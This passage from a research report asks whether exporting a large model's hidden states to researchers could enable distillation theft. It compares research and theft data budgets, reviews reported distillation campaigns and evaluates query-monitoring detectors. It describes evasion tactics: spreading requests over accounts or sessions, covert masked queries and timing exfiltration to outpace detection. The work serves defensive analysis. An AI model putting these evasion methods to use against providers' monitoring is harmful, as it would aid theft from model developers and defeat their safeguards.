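The data used to train a drafter is almost exactly what a thief would want for distillation. Li, Wang and colleagues had the large model write new answers to prompts in chat, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and several of these skills are common targets for theft. The four layers in TorchSpec include the last one, from which the trainer can calculate all the logits. Six billion tokens is also three times the middle estimate for stealing one skill.

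The drafter itself is a poor copy, since it is typically only 3% to 5% of the large model's size. Earlier versions of EAGLE trained the drafter to predict the large model's next hidden state, but Li, Wei and colleagues found that this requirement limited the benefit of more data. EAGLE-3 instead trains on tokens alone and uses hidden states only as input. That isn't an option for a thief's student model, so it may face the same limit as the earlier versions.

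Drafter training is also a weak excuse for an outsider who wants to export hidden states. A drafter is useful only alongside the large model, so the provider, or a company that hosts the model for it, would normally train the drafter.

### Which work overlaps with theft

The table applies each project's token budget to the 405B model. The volumes are for one pass over the data, without compression.

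| Work | Tokens recorded | What leaves for each token | Volume on Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (assumed size) | 1,000 | One layer | 33 MB |
| Linear probe (assumed size) | 20,000 | Three layers | 2 GB |
| Patching, 1,000 pairs of prompts (assumed size) | 20,000 | Every layer | 83 GB |
| Activation oracle, Karvonen and colleagues | 65 million | Three layers | 6.4 TB |
| Activation oracle, Bauer and colleagues | 50 million | Five layers | 8.2 TB |
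| Small autoencoder study | 50–500 million | One layer | 1.6–16 TB |
| Autoencoder for general use | 4–16 billion | One layer | 131–524 TB |
| Drafter, Kim and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Five layers | 220 TB |
| Drafter, TorchSpec | 6 billion | Four layers | 786 TB |
| Autoencoders for every layer | 4–8 billion | Every layer | 16.5–33 PB |
| Transcoders for every layer | 10 billion | Two vectors per layer | 83 PB |

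Steering, probing and patching use far less activation data than the estimated range for distillation. The lowest estimate for a theft is 300 million tokens, or 1.2 PB if hidden states are captured at every layer. That is 15,000 times the volume of the patching project and 600,000 times that of the probe. A provider could set a cap that allows all three but makes distillation impractical.

Research on activation oracles comes closer to the scale of theft. It uses about a fifth of the tokens in the lowest theft estimate, but less than a hundredth of the bytes because it records only a few layers. A thief who recorded only one layer, however, would need just 9.8 TB for 300 million tokens, about as much as Bauer and colleagues' five-layer run. A cap on tokens would therefore separate the research from the theft better than a cap on bytes, though not by a wide margin.

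The amount of data used to train dictionaries overlaps with the amount needed to copy a model through its hidden states. Even an autoencoder for a single layer uses more tokens than the middle estimate for stealing one skill. Training autoencoders for every layer takes as many bytes as stealing the hidden states of every layer for the same number of tokens. The token counts for training draft models also overlap with those for theft, though draft models use fewer layers.

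A limit of 100 million tokens per project would allow probes, steering, patching, current oracles and the smallest autoencoder studies, but not a project like Gemma Scope. A limit of 20 billion would allow every project in the table if each token counted once, and would still be too low for training a strong general student at the middle estimate of 100 billion. But it would also allow the theft of a single skill, which takes 10 billion tokens at the highest estimate.

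## What providers have detected in text-distillation campaigns

A limit on volume can't distinguish stealing one skill from training a dictionary, so a provider that allows such research would need other signs of theft. The closest evidence on how well providers detect theft is from campaigns that took text, and almost all of it comes from the targets and the US government. The counts of exchanges and accounts are their measurements, but the averages are calculated and the token totals depend on an assumed length.

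### Many accounts with little traffic each

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a regular customer. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

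Since most accounts looked ordinary, Anthropic searched for what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Many prompts were near copies of each other and focused on a few skills, such as coding with tools. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to identify the labs. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

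The operators knew that providers look for such patterns. They bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Later campaigns were larger. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a June 10 letter in which Anthropic told a US Senate committee that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day.

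Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That peak averages up to about 860 exchanges per account per day. Few people would type that many questions, but a developer running several coding agents could plausibly reach that number, because agents call a model many times for each task.

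The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes two methods Anthropic reported that did not use bulk queries. Some labs rerouted their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers, so the prompts came from real people. Others bought transcripts from proxy operators, who had saved their customers' conversations without asking. A lab that trains on bought transcripts may never have sent the provider a request.

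### OpenAI's July campaign and the joint advisory

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on September 30 was much smaller and targeted protected reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dates from the first week of July. CyberScoop reports that on July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fit the same pattern, an average of four each. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. No sensible limit on requests per user would have stopped this, so OpenAI had to recognize the pattern.

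OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

In a joint advisory published the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

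The agencies recommend that providers watch for three patterns of use:

- accounts that use far more than their type of subscription would suggest
- new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed
- throughput on the scale of a large company

The agencies also recommend that providers share information with each other, because the companies spread requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes. They further suggest that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, but say the companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

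Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

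China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common and neutral technique. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the 151 million exchanges, according to Internazionale.

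### How many tokens the campaigns may have taken

Providers mostly count exchanges, but the data needed to copy a model is measured in tokens. The table assumes that the model wrote 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, per exchange, and also shows totals for 500 and 10,000 tokens per exchange. It excludes prompt tokens because a student model learns mainly from the teacher's output. The Gemini campaign is described in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

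| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | At 500 tokens | At 2,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 24–25 | 16,000 | 8 million | 32 million | 160 million |
| Gemini, one campaign | 100,000 | 50 million | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 150,000 | 75 million | 300 million | 1.5 billion |
| Claude, Moonshot | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 6.8 billion | 34 billion |
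| Claude, MiniMax | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 26 billion | 130 billion |
| Claude, Alibaba, April 22 – June 5 | 28.8 million | 14 billion | 58 billion | 288 billion |
| Claude, Alibaba, May – July | 151 million | 76 billion | 302 billion | 1.5 trillion |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The assumed length could also be too short or too long. A grade may be a few words and an agent's next command may be one line, but a full reasoning trace can run to many thousands of tokens.

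At 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected more than the highest estimate for copying one skill (10 billion tokens), and Alibaba's operators collected three times the middle estimate for a strong general student (100 billion tokens). These totals overstate how much useful training data the labs got, because many prompts were nearly identical.

Even 302 billion tokens take up only 1.2 TB as text. Transfer size is therefore close to useless for detecting a thief who takes text, though it could reveal one who takes hidden states.

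### Reasoning traces compared with summaries

Several campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, and two providers have tested how much that reasoning helps a student model. OpenAI described its experiment on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either the teacher's exact reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that users see. The copies trained on the exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that they were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

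Anthropic found a similar gap in coding. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. These figures come from 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defenses.

Both companies withhold exact traces and have an interest in showing that withholding them matters. But an independent paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), found that after further reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current APIs helped students as much as full hidden traces did.

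The experiments don't show that hidden states are more valuable than reasoning traces, though both are intermediate results. A reasoning trace is text, so a student of any design can train on it in the ordinary way. Hidden states are in the teacher's own coordinates, which a student has to learn to translate. The providers compared one kind of text with another, so their results give no value for *g*, the factor by which hidden states reduce the token budget.

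Hidden states recorded while a model reasons can reveal the reasoning. The final hidden state gives the logits, and the token the model chose usually has one of the highest. The hidden state after the first layer probably also identifies the current token in most cases, because it is that token's starting vector plus one layer's change. A provider that hides reasoning from its customers but exports activations from the same passages would therefore reveal much of it. For the 405B model, one layer's hidden states for a 10,000-token trace take up 328 MB, so even a 2 GB allowance for training a probe would cover six traces.

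### Caught during collection or found later

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic called this view of a campaign unprecedented, which suggests that it had usually detected other campaigns later or seen less of them. The MiniMax campaign reached 13 million exchanges in total, so even this detection may not have been early.

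OpenAI also stopped the July campaign against its models during collection, about four weeks after the earliest activity it observed. The campaign made few requests, but each may have yielded a reasoning trace.

The Alibaba case shows that detecting a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. Anthropic sent its letter to the Senate committee five days after the last exchange it counted, so the company was watching closely. Yet its later total for May to July was at least 122 million exchanges higher than the figure in the letter. Those additional exchanges either took place after June 5 or were missed in the first count.

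Other activity became public long afterward. The agencies' accusations cover activity going back to late 2024, nearly two years before they published the advisory. Purchased transcripts are probably even harder to detect in time, because the original conversations may come from paying customers who don't know anyone is saving them.

Defenses have improved since the summer. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that it had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so the harvest of ordinary answers may have fallen by less. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of their first attempt and refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

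According to 新智元, OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, often a whole network at once. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this progress came from making the reasoning harder to extract, which works even when the provider hasn't identified the attacker. Anthropic, for example, stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation. The test results also cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and Anthropic can't count attacks it doesn't detect.

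Providers can describe only the campaigns they found, and they found them largely by looking for repetition and coordination among accounts. A patient thief with one account, varied prompts and a real business would leave few of these signs. Nobody knows how many such thieves there are, so we can't estimate from the published cases what share of campaigns providers detect.

### What carries over to a research program

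A program that gives activations to a few dozen named teams differs from a public API in ways that help and hurt the provider.

The main advantage of a research program is that a thief can't spread requests over many accounts. With 24,000 accounts, a thief needs only about 420,000 tokens from each to collect 10 billion. A dishonest research team would have to request all 10 billion itself, and the provider would know whom to ask about it.

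In February, Anthropic listed security research programs, educational accounts and startups among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Posing as a researcher is already a familiar tactic, so a program that relies on identity would depend heavily on vetting.

The signals that worked against text campaigns would mostly be missing or misleading. There would be no network of fake accounts or shared payment method to trace. Repetition would be weak evidence, because a patching study runs almost the same prompt thousands of times. A narrow focus is also normal, since a team studying how a model does arithmetic will send it arithmetic prompts. Statistical detectors would have to distinguish between projects that look alike in these respects.

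The content of the requests may give providers even less evidence of copying. Providers can train classifiers to recognize attempts to extract reasoning, because the user has to get the model to write something it shouldn't, but someone collecting hidden states can run ordinary documents through the model.

How quickly the provider reacts would matter more than it does for text. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief who went unnoticed for 27 days, roughly as long as OpenAI's July campaign lasted, could take the hidden states of every layer of the 405B model for about 700 million tokens, more than twice the lowest estimate for copying one skill. A thief who took only one layer could cover 89 billion tokens. If the provider reacted within two hours, as Anthropic did in its fastest cases, the thief would get only 2.2 million tokens' worth of every layer, or 275 million of one layer, just short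 of the lowest estimate.

Saved activations could be traded too, as saved transcripts are. An honest team may keep terabytes of activations on its own disks for months, and an employee could sell them or a hacker could steal them. The provider would see only the original, approved download in its logs.

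## Whether theft could be told apart from research

A provider can use the volume of data requested to tell a thief from a team that trains probes or patches activations, but not from a team that trains dictionaries. The other signals a provider could log help little, because a thief and a dictionary team can make almost the same requests. Published detectors examine the text that users send, but a thief who wants hidden states can send ordinary text.

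### What an activation service could log

The volumes in this table are for Llama 3.1 405B. Those for theft come from estimated token budgets, and those for research come from published ones. The other entries are inferred from how each kind of work proceeds, because no provider appears to have published logs from such a service.

| Signal | Thief | Small project (probing, steering, patching) | Dictionary training | Who looks alike |
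|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | From 1.2 PB for every layer or 9.8 TB for one; less if compressed | 33 MB to 83 GB | 131 TB to 33 PB | Thief and dictionary team |
| Distinct tokens | 300 million or more | 1,000 to 20,000 | 4 to 16 billion | Thief and dictionary team |
| Share of layers read | One layer or all | One to three; all for patching | One layer or all | All three |
| Breadth of prompts | Wide for a general student, narrow for one skill | Narrow, with many near copies | Usually wide | Depends on the thief's aim |
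| Reading or intervening | Reading | Patching and steering intervene, probing reads | Reading, with interventions later | Thief, probing team and dictionary team |
| Fit with declared project | Poor if posing as a small project, good if posing as a dictionary team | Good | Good | Thief and dictionary team |
| Links between accounts | None, or several fronts | Colleagues in one lab | Colleagues, or labs that share the work | All three |

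The number of bytes transferred is a weak signal of theft, because a thief can compress the hidden states. The smallest plausible theft would take 154 GB, less than twice the volume of the patching study. The number of tokens is harder to reduce, because a student model needs a certain amount of text whatever the format, though a thief might record only the most useful tokens.

The provider also has to count distinct tokens rather than every token processed. Patching one ten-token prompt in the 405B model takes 1,260 runs, which process 12,600 tokens, so 1,000 pairs of prompts take 12.6 million. Only 20,000 of those tokens are distinct, and counting every run would make the study look 630 times larger than it is.

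The share of layers read does little by itself to distinguish theft from research. The patching study reads all 126 layers, as a thief might. A team training a single autoencoder reads one, as does a thief who wants only logits. The number of hidden states taken, which is the number of layers times the number of distinct tokens, is much more informative. It is 2.5 million for the patching study and 38 billion for the smallest theft that captures every layer.

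The range of subjects in the text is also ambiguous evidence. A thief who wants a general student needs a wide sample of text, but so does a team training a dictionary. A thief who wants one skill sends text on one subject, as most small research projects do. This thief needs hundreds of millions of tokens of different problems, so low repetition might distinguish the theft from a patching study of arithmetic, which reuses a few templates thousands of times. It would not distinguish the theft from training a dictionary on mathematical reasoning, which also takes varied text on one subject.

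Patching and steering change the model's hidden states during a run, which someone who only wants a copy has no need to do. But probing and collecting data for a dictionary only read the hidden states, as a thief would. An honest dictionary team would normally return later to switch features on and off and watch how the answers change, but by then the provider has already handed over the data. A thief could also run a few interventions as cover with almost no effort.

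Comparing requests with the declared project works well against a thief who claims to be running a small one. If a team declared a probe on three layers and 20,000 prompts, a request for every layer over 300 million tokens would clearly not match. A thief who declares a dictionary project from the start avoids this mismatch, because honest dictionary projects use as many tokens as stealing one skill. The provider could ask to see the finished dictionary, but the thief could produce one, since the same recording can train both a dictionary and a student model.

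Finally, a thief might split the work among several accounts so that each looks like a small project. Collecting 300 million distinct tokens would take 15,000 accounts at 20,000 tokens each, which is impossible in a program of named laboratories. It would take only five accounts at 65 million tokens each, the size of the activation-oracle training set of Karvonen and colleagues. Links between accounts are weak evidence of theft in such a program, because honest colleagues share networks and payment methods, and collaborating laboratories often run the same prompts.

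### PRADA and the distances between queries

Published detectors rely mostly on the queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) introduced PRADA, which they believed was the first general method of this kind, for models that classify images. For each new image from a customer, PRADA measures its distance to the most similar earlier image in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and checks whether the rest follow a bell curve. The check gives a score between 0 and 1, and a score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

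Ordinary images gave distances close to a bell curve. The attacks of the time created many synthetic images by changing earlier ones in fixed-size steps, so the same distances recurred and produced spikes in the curve.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms among the simulated honest customers. On a model that reads traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one attack entirely. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. The queries in a patching study resemble the car's, because they repeat nearly the same prompt many times.

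Most of the alarms came soon after an attack switched from natural images to synthetic ones. A thief collecting hidden states doesn't need to make that switch, because any document produces them. Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew the detection method could evade it by adding three to ten useless queries for every query the attack needed.

PRADA does not transfer well to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested the original procedure on queries to language models. The procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so a flag was no evidence of an attack.

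### Comparing traffic with a benign baseline

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong proposed in June 2026 judges a whole window of traffic instead of single queries. An encoder turns each query into a vector, so that queries on similar subjects get similar vectors. The detector then compares 1,500 new queries with samples of past honest traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

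MMD² = similarity within the window + similarity within the baseline − 2 × similarity between them

Each term is an average over pairs of queries. If two honest windows cover the same mix of subjects and all three averages are 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If the new window is entirely about medicine, its queries resemble each other more and the baseline queries less. With averages of 0.6 within the new window, 0.3 within the baseline and 0.2 between the two, the result is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. The provider can set the alarm threshold without examples of attacks by comparing honest windows with each other and picking a value that 95% of those comparisons stay below.

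Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows of traffic. It caught every window in which attack queries made up at least a quarter of the traffic, 93.7% of windows in which they made up a tenth, and 59.0% of windows in which they made up a twentieth. The detector needs large windows. In another test on five of the pairings, with attack queries at a twentieth of the traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

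The baseline must be free of attack queries. When they made up 5% of it, false alarms rose to 62.7%, because honest traffic no longer matched the baseline. Liu and colleagues add that honest traffic drifts over time, that they tested the detector offline, and that it uses only the text of the queries.

Some of the pairings were also fairly easy to tell apart, such as honest users sending film reviews and an attacker sending text from Wikipedia. Real traffic is messier, and Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the MMD test on real chatbot conversations. The test gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although its thresholds were meant to give them in 1%.

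Khilar's detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. In 17 weeks of data held back for a final test, it caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns spread over 50 accounts, with about 2% false alarms. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of accounts in each window. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

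The detector also can't determine why accounts change subject together. Simulated honest groups running a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts set it off in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Khilar concludes that it detects coordinated changes of subject, not extraction. It was more useful when the provider already knew some of the accounts in a campaign, for instance from payment records. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of them, though this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set the threshold with hindsight.

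Either method would work poorly in a research program. Each honest project has its own narrow subject, so 1,500 arithmetic prompts from a patching study could look as unusual as an attack. A thief running a broad sample of web text might stay close to the baseline, as a dictionary-learning team would.

A benchmark from October supports this concern. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three query detectors, including MMD and PRADA, against six extraction methods. The detectors caught queries generated from templates, but natural queries from a fixed pool looked largely benign.

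### A honeypot for curious attackers

Knowledge Trap, another system from June 2026, is designed to waste a thief's queries (Dai and Dong, 2026, *Let Them Steal*). It is aimed at an attacker who chooses each question from the names and terms in earlier answers. The system gives every query a suspicion score. Once the score passes 0.6, it adds a mention of a true but useless topic to the answer, such as an obsolete medical theory. If the attacker asks about that topic, the answer leads to more of the same kind. Each field has 1,500 such topics.

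A test of the defense used GPT-4.1 as the original model and measured how often the copy gave the same answer. After 500 queries, average agreement across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks was 44.0% without the defense and 37.8% with it. None of 8,242 legitimate benchmark questions triggered the defense's trap.

A small research project would probably be flagged as possible theft. The score starts at 0.20, adds 0.15 for a query of at least eight tokens and up to 0.35 as the session continues, and adds more for words such as "define" and "explain". With the settings from the main experiments, a session of 179 prompts of that length passes 0.6 even without any suspicious words. Dai and Dong report that 95% of scores for heavy honest users were no higher than 0.57, but a study with thousands of prompts in one session would score higher.

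The trap would do little against someone collecting hidden states. It works by influencing the attacker's next question, so attackers with a fixed list of questions lost almost nothing. A thief who runs stored documents through a model is in effect using a fixed list, and may never read an answer. Attackers could also weaken the trap by dividing their queries among sessions. With 20 sessions, the trap reduced agreement on medical questions by 1.1 percentage points instead of 8.2, and the smaller reduction could not be distinguished from zero.

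None of these papers tests a detector on requests for activations. PRADA was tested on images, and the other detectors on text. The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes query monitoring among the defenses for language models, but its basic threat model, like the October benchmark's, gives the attacker no access to the model's internals. A detector for an activation service could use evidence unavailable to these systems, such as which layers a team reads and how many distinct tokens it records. Its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown, and measuring them would require logs from honest research.

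### One thief among 500 users

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose that a program has 500 users and one of them is a thief, and that the detector catches 95% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. All these figures are assumptions. On average, one round of testing produces 0.95 correct alerts and 499 × 0.01 = 4.99 false ones, so

share of alerts that are right = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4.99) ≈ 16%

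This is tolerable in a research program because the provider gets about six alerts and can call six laboratories it already knows. It can ask what the data is for, compare the answer with the project plan and look at the results so far. An honest team loses about an hour, and the provider doesn't have to cut anyone off while it checks.

If a public API had 10 million customers and the same proportion of thieves, 16% of alerts would still be correct, but there would be about 119,000 alerts, nearly 100,000 of them about honest customers. The provider couldn't call every flagged customer, so it would have to restrict accounts automatically or set a much stricter threshold, which would let more thieves through. If only 100 of the 10 million customers were thieves, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

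The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At the 11.6% that Khilar measured for MMD, the program with 500 users would get 58 false alarms per round, and under 2% of its alerts would be right. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that an honest user is flagged. With weekly tests and a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest user would have a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, if false alarms were independent from week to week.

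The provider probably couldn't tell theft apart from research. A detector that responds to volume would flag the same dictionary teams each time, and the provider would learn nothing new from the fifth alert about a team. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and were fully independent of it, a user who failed both would have about a 95% chance of being a thief. Checks on bytes and tokens are far from independent, since a large honest project uses many of both. Asking a team about its methods would be a better second check, although a thief with real research skills could pass it.

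### When the requests match

Suppose a thief copies the request pattern of an honest dictionary project exactly, with the same kind of text, the same layers and the same schedule. Whatever alarm the thief sets off, the honest project sets off just as often. Khilar turns this into a limit for any detector that sees only the requests:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with a matching honest group

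If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, and an honest project matching the theft runs in one week out of ten, no detector can catch more than 10% of these thefts. If a matching project is always running, the limit is 1%, which the provider could achieve by raising alarms at random.

Most thieves would not match an honest project perfectly, and a small difference becomes easier to see over time. By another standard result that Khilar applies, the best test needs on average about

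ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ *D* weeks

where *D* measures how much a week's data with a thief differs from a week's data without one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an assumed *D* of 0.5, that is about nine weeks. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief needs only 11 days to take the hidden states of every layer for 300 million tokens.

### What cryptography says about hidden intentions

A thief does not always need to imitate an honest project. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed that, for some kinds of function, a learner can ask questions without revealing their purpose to anyone else. An eavesdropper who sees every question and answer can learn no more, with any realistic amount of computing, than it could from random examples.

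The simplest case is a noisy parity function, which outputs whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, but is occasionally wrong. Finding the subset from random examples is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers assume no efficient method can solve. Finding it is easy if the learner can choose the inputs. The learner sets one bit to one and the rest to zero, and the output shows whether that bit belongs to the subset. Repeating each query deals with the noise.

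Such questions would be obvious to a monitor, so the covert learner adds a mask to each one. If LPN is hard, the masked question looks like a random string of bits. The learner knows how it made the mask and can correct for its effect on the answer, while the monitor can't.

Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, provided the tree's size grows only polynomially with the number of input bits. They also covered one part of learning more general functions, which is finding the small groups of bits whose parity is most closely related to the output. Both results need a stronger form of the LPN assumption. Canetti and Karchmer name hosted machine-learning models as an application and say their results raise doubts about defenses that monitor queries.

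Karchmer made that argument precise in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defense tries to detect theft by analyzing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops malicious clients from copying the model. Covert learning defeats a seemingly valid way to prove that a defense has both properties, which is to admit only queries that look like random examples and show that nobody can learn the model from random examples. Covert learning's queries look random to any efficient monitor but carry more information. Karchmer proved that, unless the stronger LPN assumption is false, no efficient observational defense with a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

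The theorems leave open whether a provider could detect the theft of a language model, because they cover functions much simpler than a transformer and their covert queries imitate random bits. A random string of tokens would look very strange to a language model's provider. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions of inputs, but only those in which each part of the input is independent of the rest, and the words in a sentence are not independent. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to quantum data, which is no closer to language. The main lesson for a provider is that no query monitor can be guaranteed to work for every kind of model.

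The theorems also don't rule out limiting volume as a defense. Masking hides a query's purpose, but the monitor can still count the queries, and masking requires additional random examples. If a copy takes at least 300 million tokens, a thief limited to 100 million can't make one, however innocent the requests look. Such a limit gives up some completeness in Karchmer's sense, because it also stops honest teams that need billions of tokens.

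## How the form of access changes what leaves and what can be checked

If every hidden state a researcher uses has to leave the provider's systems, a tight cap on how much data can leave stops both thieves and teams training dictionaries. But if the researcher's code runs next to the model, or the researcher works inside the provider's own environment, most of the data stays on the provider's systems.

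### One probe, three arrangements

Suppose a team wants to train a linear probe that detects lies in a model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 405B. Assume the team has 3,000 transcripts, with replies averaging 100 tokens.

With raw export, the provider runs the transcripts and sends the team the hidden state of every token in every reply. One layer comes to 9.8 GB and all 126 layers to 1.2 TB. The team can then try different layers and train as many probes as it likes without asking again. The provider can check the request before sending the files, but afterwards it can't tell whether the team trained a probe, trained a student or passed the files to someone else. A contract can require the team to delete the files, but the provider has no technical way to confirm that it did.

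With server-side execution, the team sends code instead. If the code averages the vectors over each reply, it returns 3,000 vectors per layer, or 98 MB. Shrinking each average to 256 numbers, as Goyal, Cen and Ho did in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), reduces the 98 MB to 1.5 MB. If the team also trains the probe on the server, it needs only the finished 33 KB probe. The provider can read the code, see what it returns and refuse a job that returns too much.

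In on-site work, the team uses the provider's equipment, reads whatever its permissions allow and leaves with a written report. The report is well under a megabyte of text, and someone at the provider can read all of it. But people also remember what they saw, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could carry know-how from one to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines two protections that would help: clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analyzing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but have no part in their own organization's competitive decisions.

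### How NDIF runs an experiment

The best-known example of server-side execution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that hosts large open-weight models for researchers. NDIF's *Get Started* offers free access with an API key, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models. Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a Python package. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes what happens next:

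1. The researcher writes ordinary code that refers to values inside the model, for example the output of layer 80 for the last token, and marks the values to return.
2. nnsight turns the code into a graph, which is a list of operations and the values that pass between them.
3. The setting "remote=True" sends the graph to NDIF's server.
4. NDIF runs the model with the researcher's operations inserted. It splits a model as large as the 405B across many GPUs.
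5. The marked values come back to the researcher.

A small change to the code, such as saving the hidden state of every token at every layer, can turn server-side execution into raw export. Running code on the server therefore protects a model only if the service limits what it returns.

NDIF has little reason to set such limits against theft, because anyone can download the models it hosts. *Get Started* lists no cap on the length of jobs or the size of downloads. NDIF mainly restricts who may use the service. It says its publicly funded computers are for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator.

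A provider of a closed model could add the limits without much difficulty. The server receives the graph before it runs anything, so it can work out how many numbers the job will return. Judging what the numbers mean is harder. A user might describe the output as one "truth score" per document but hide part of a hidden state in the digits. Even so, at 32 bits per score, 100,000 documents would yield at most 400 KB.

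Patching and steering need a separate limit because they let a researcher set the input to a layer, which the published mathematical attacks on single layers require. For jobs that insert arbitrary vectors, a provider could return only text or single scores, which are enough for most patching and steering.

### What frontier developers offered by December 2026

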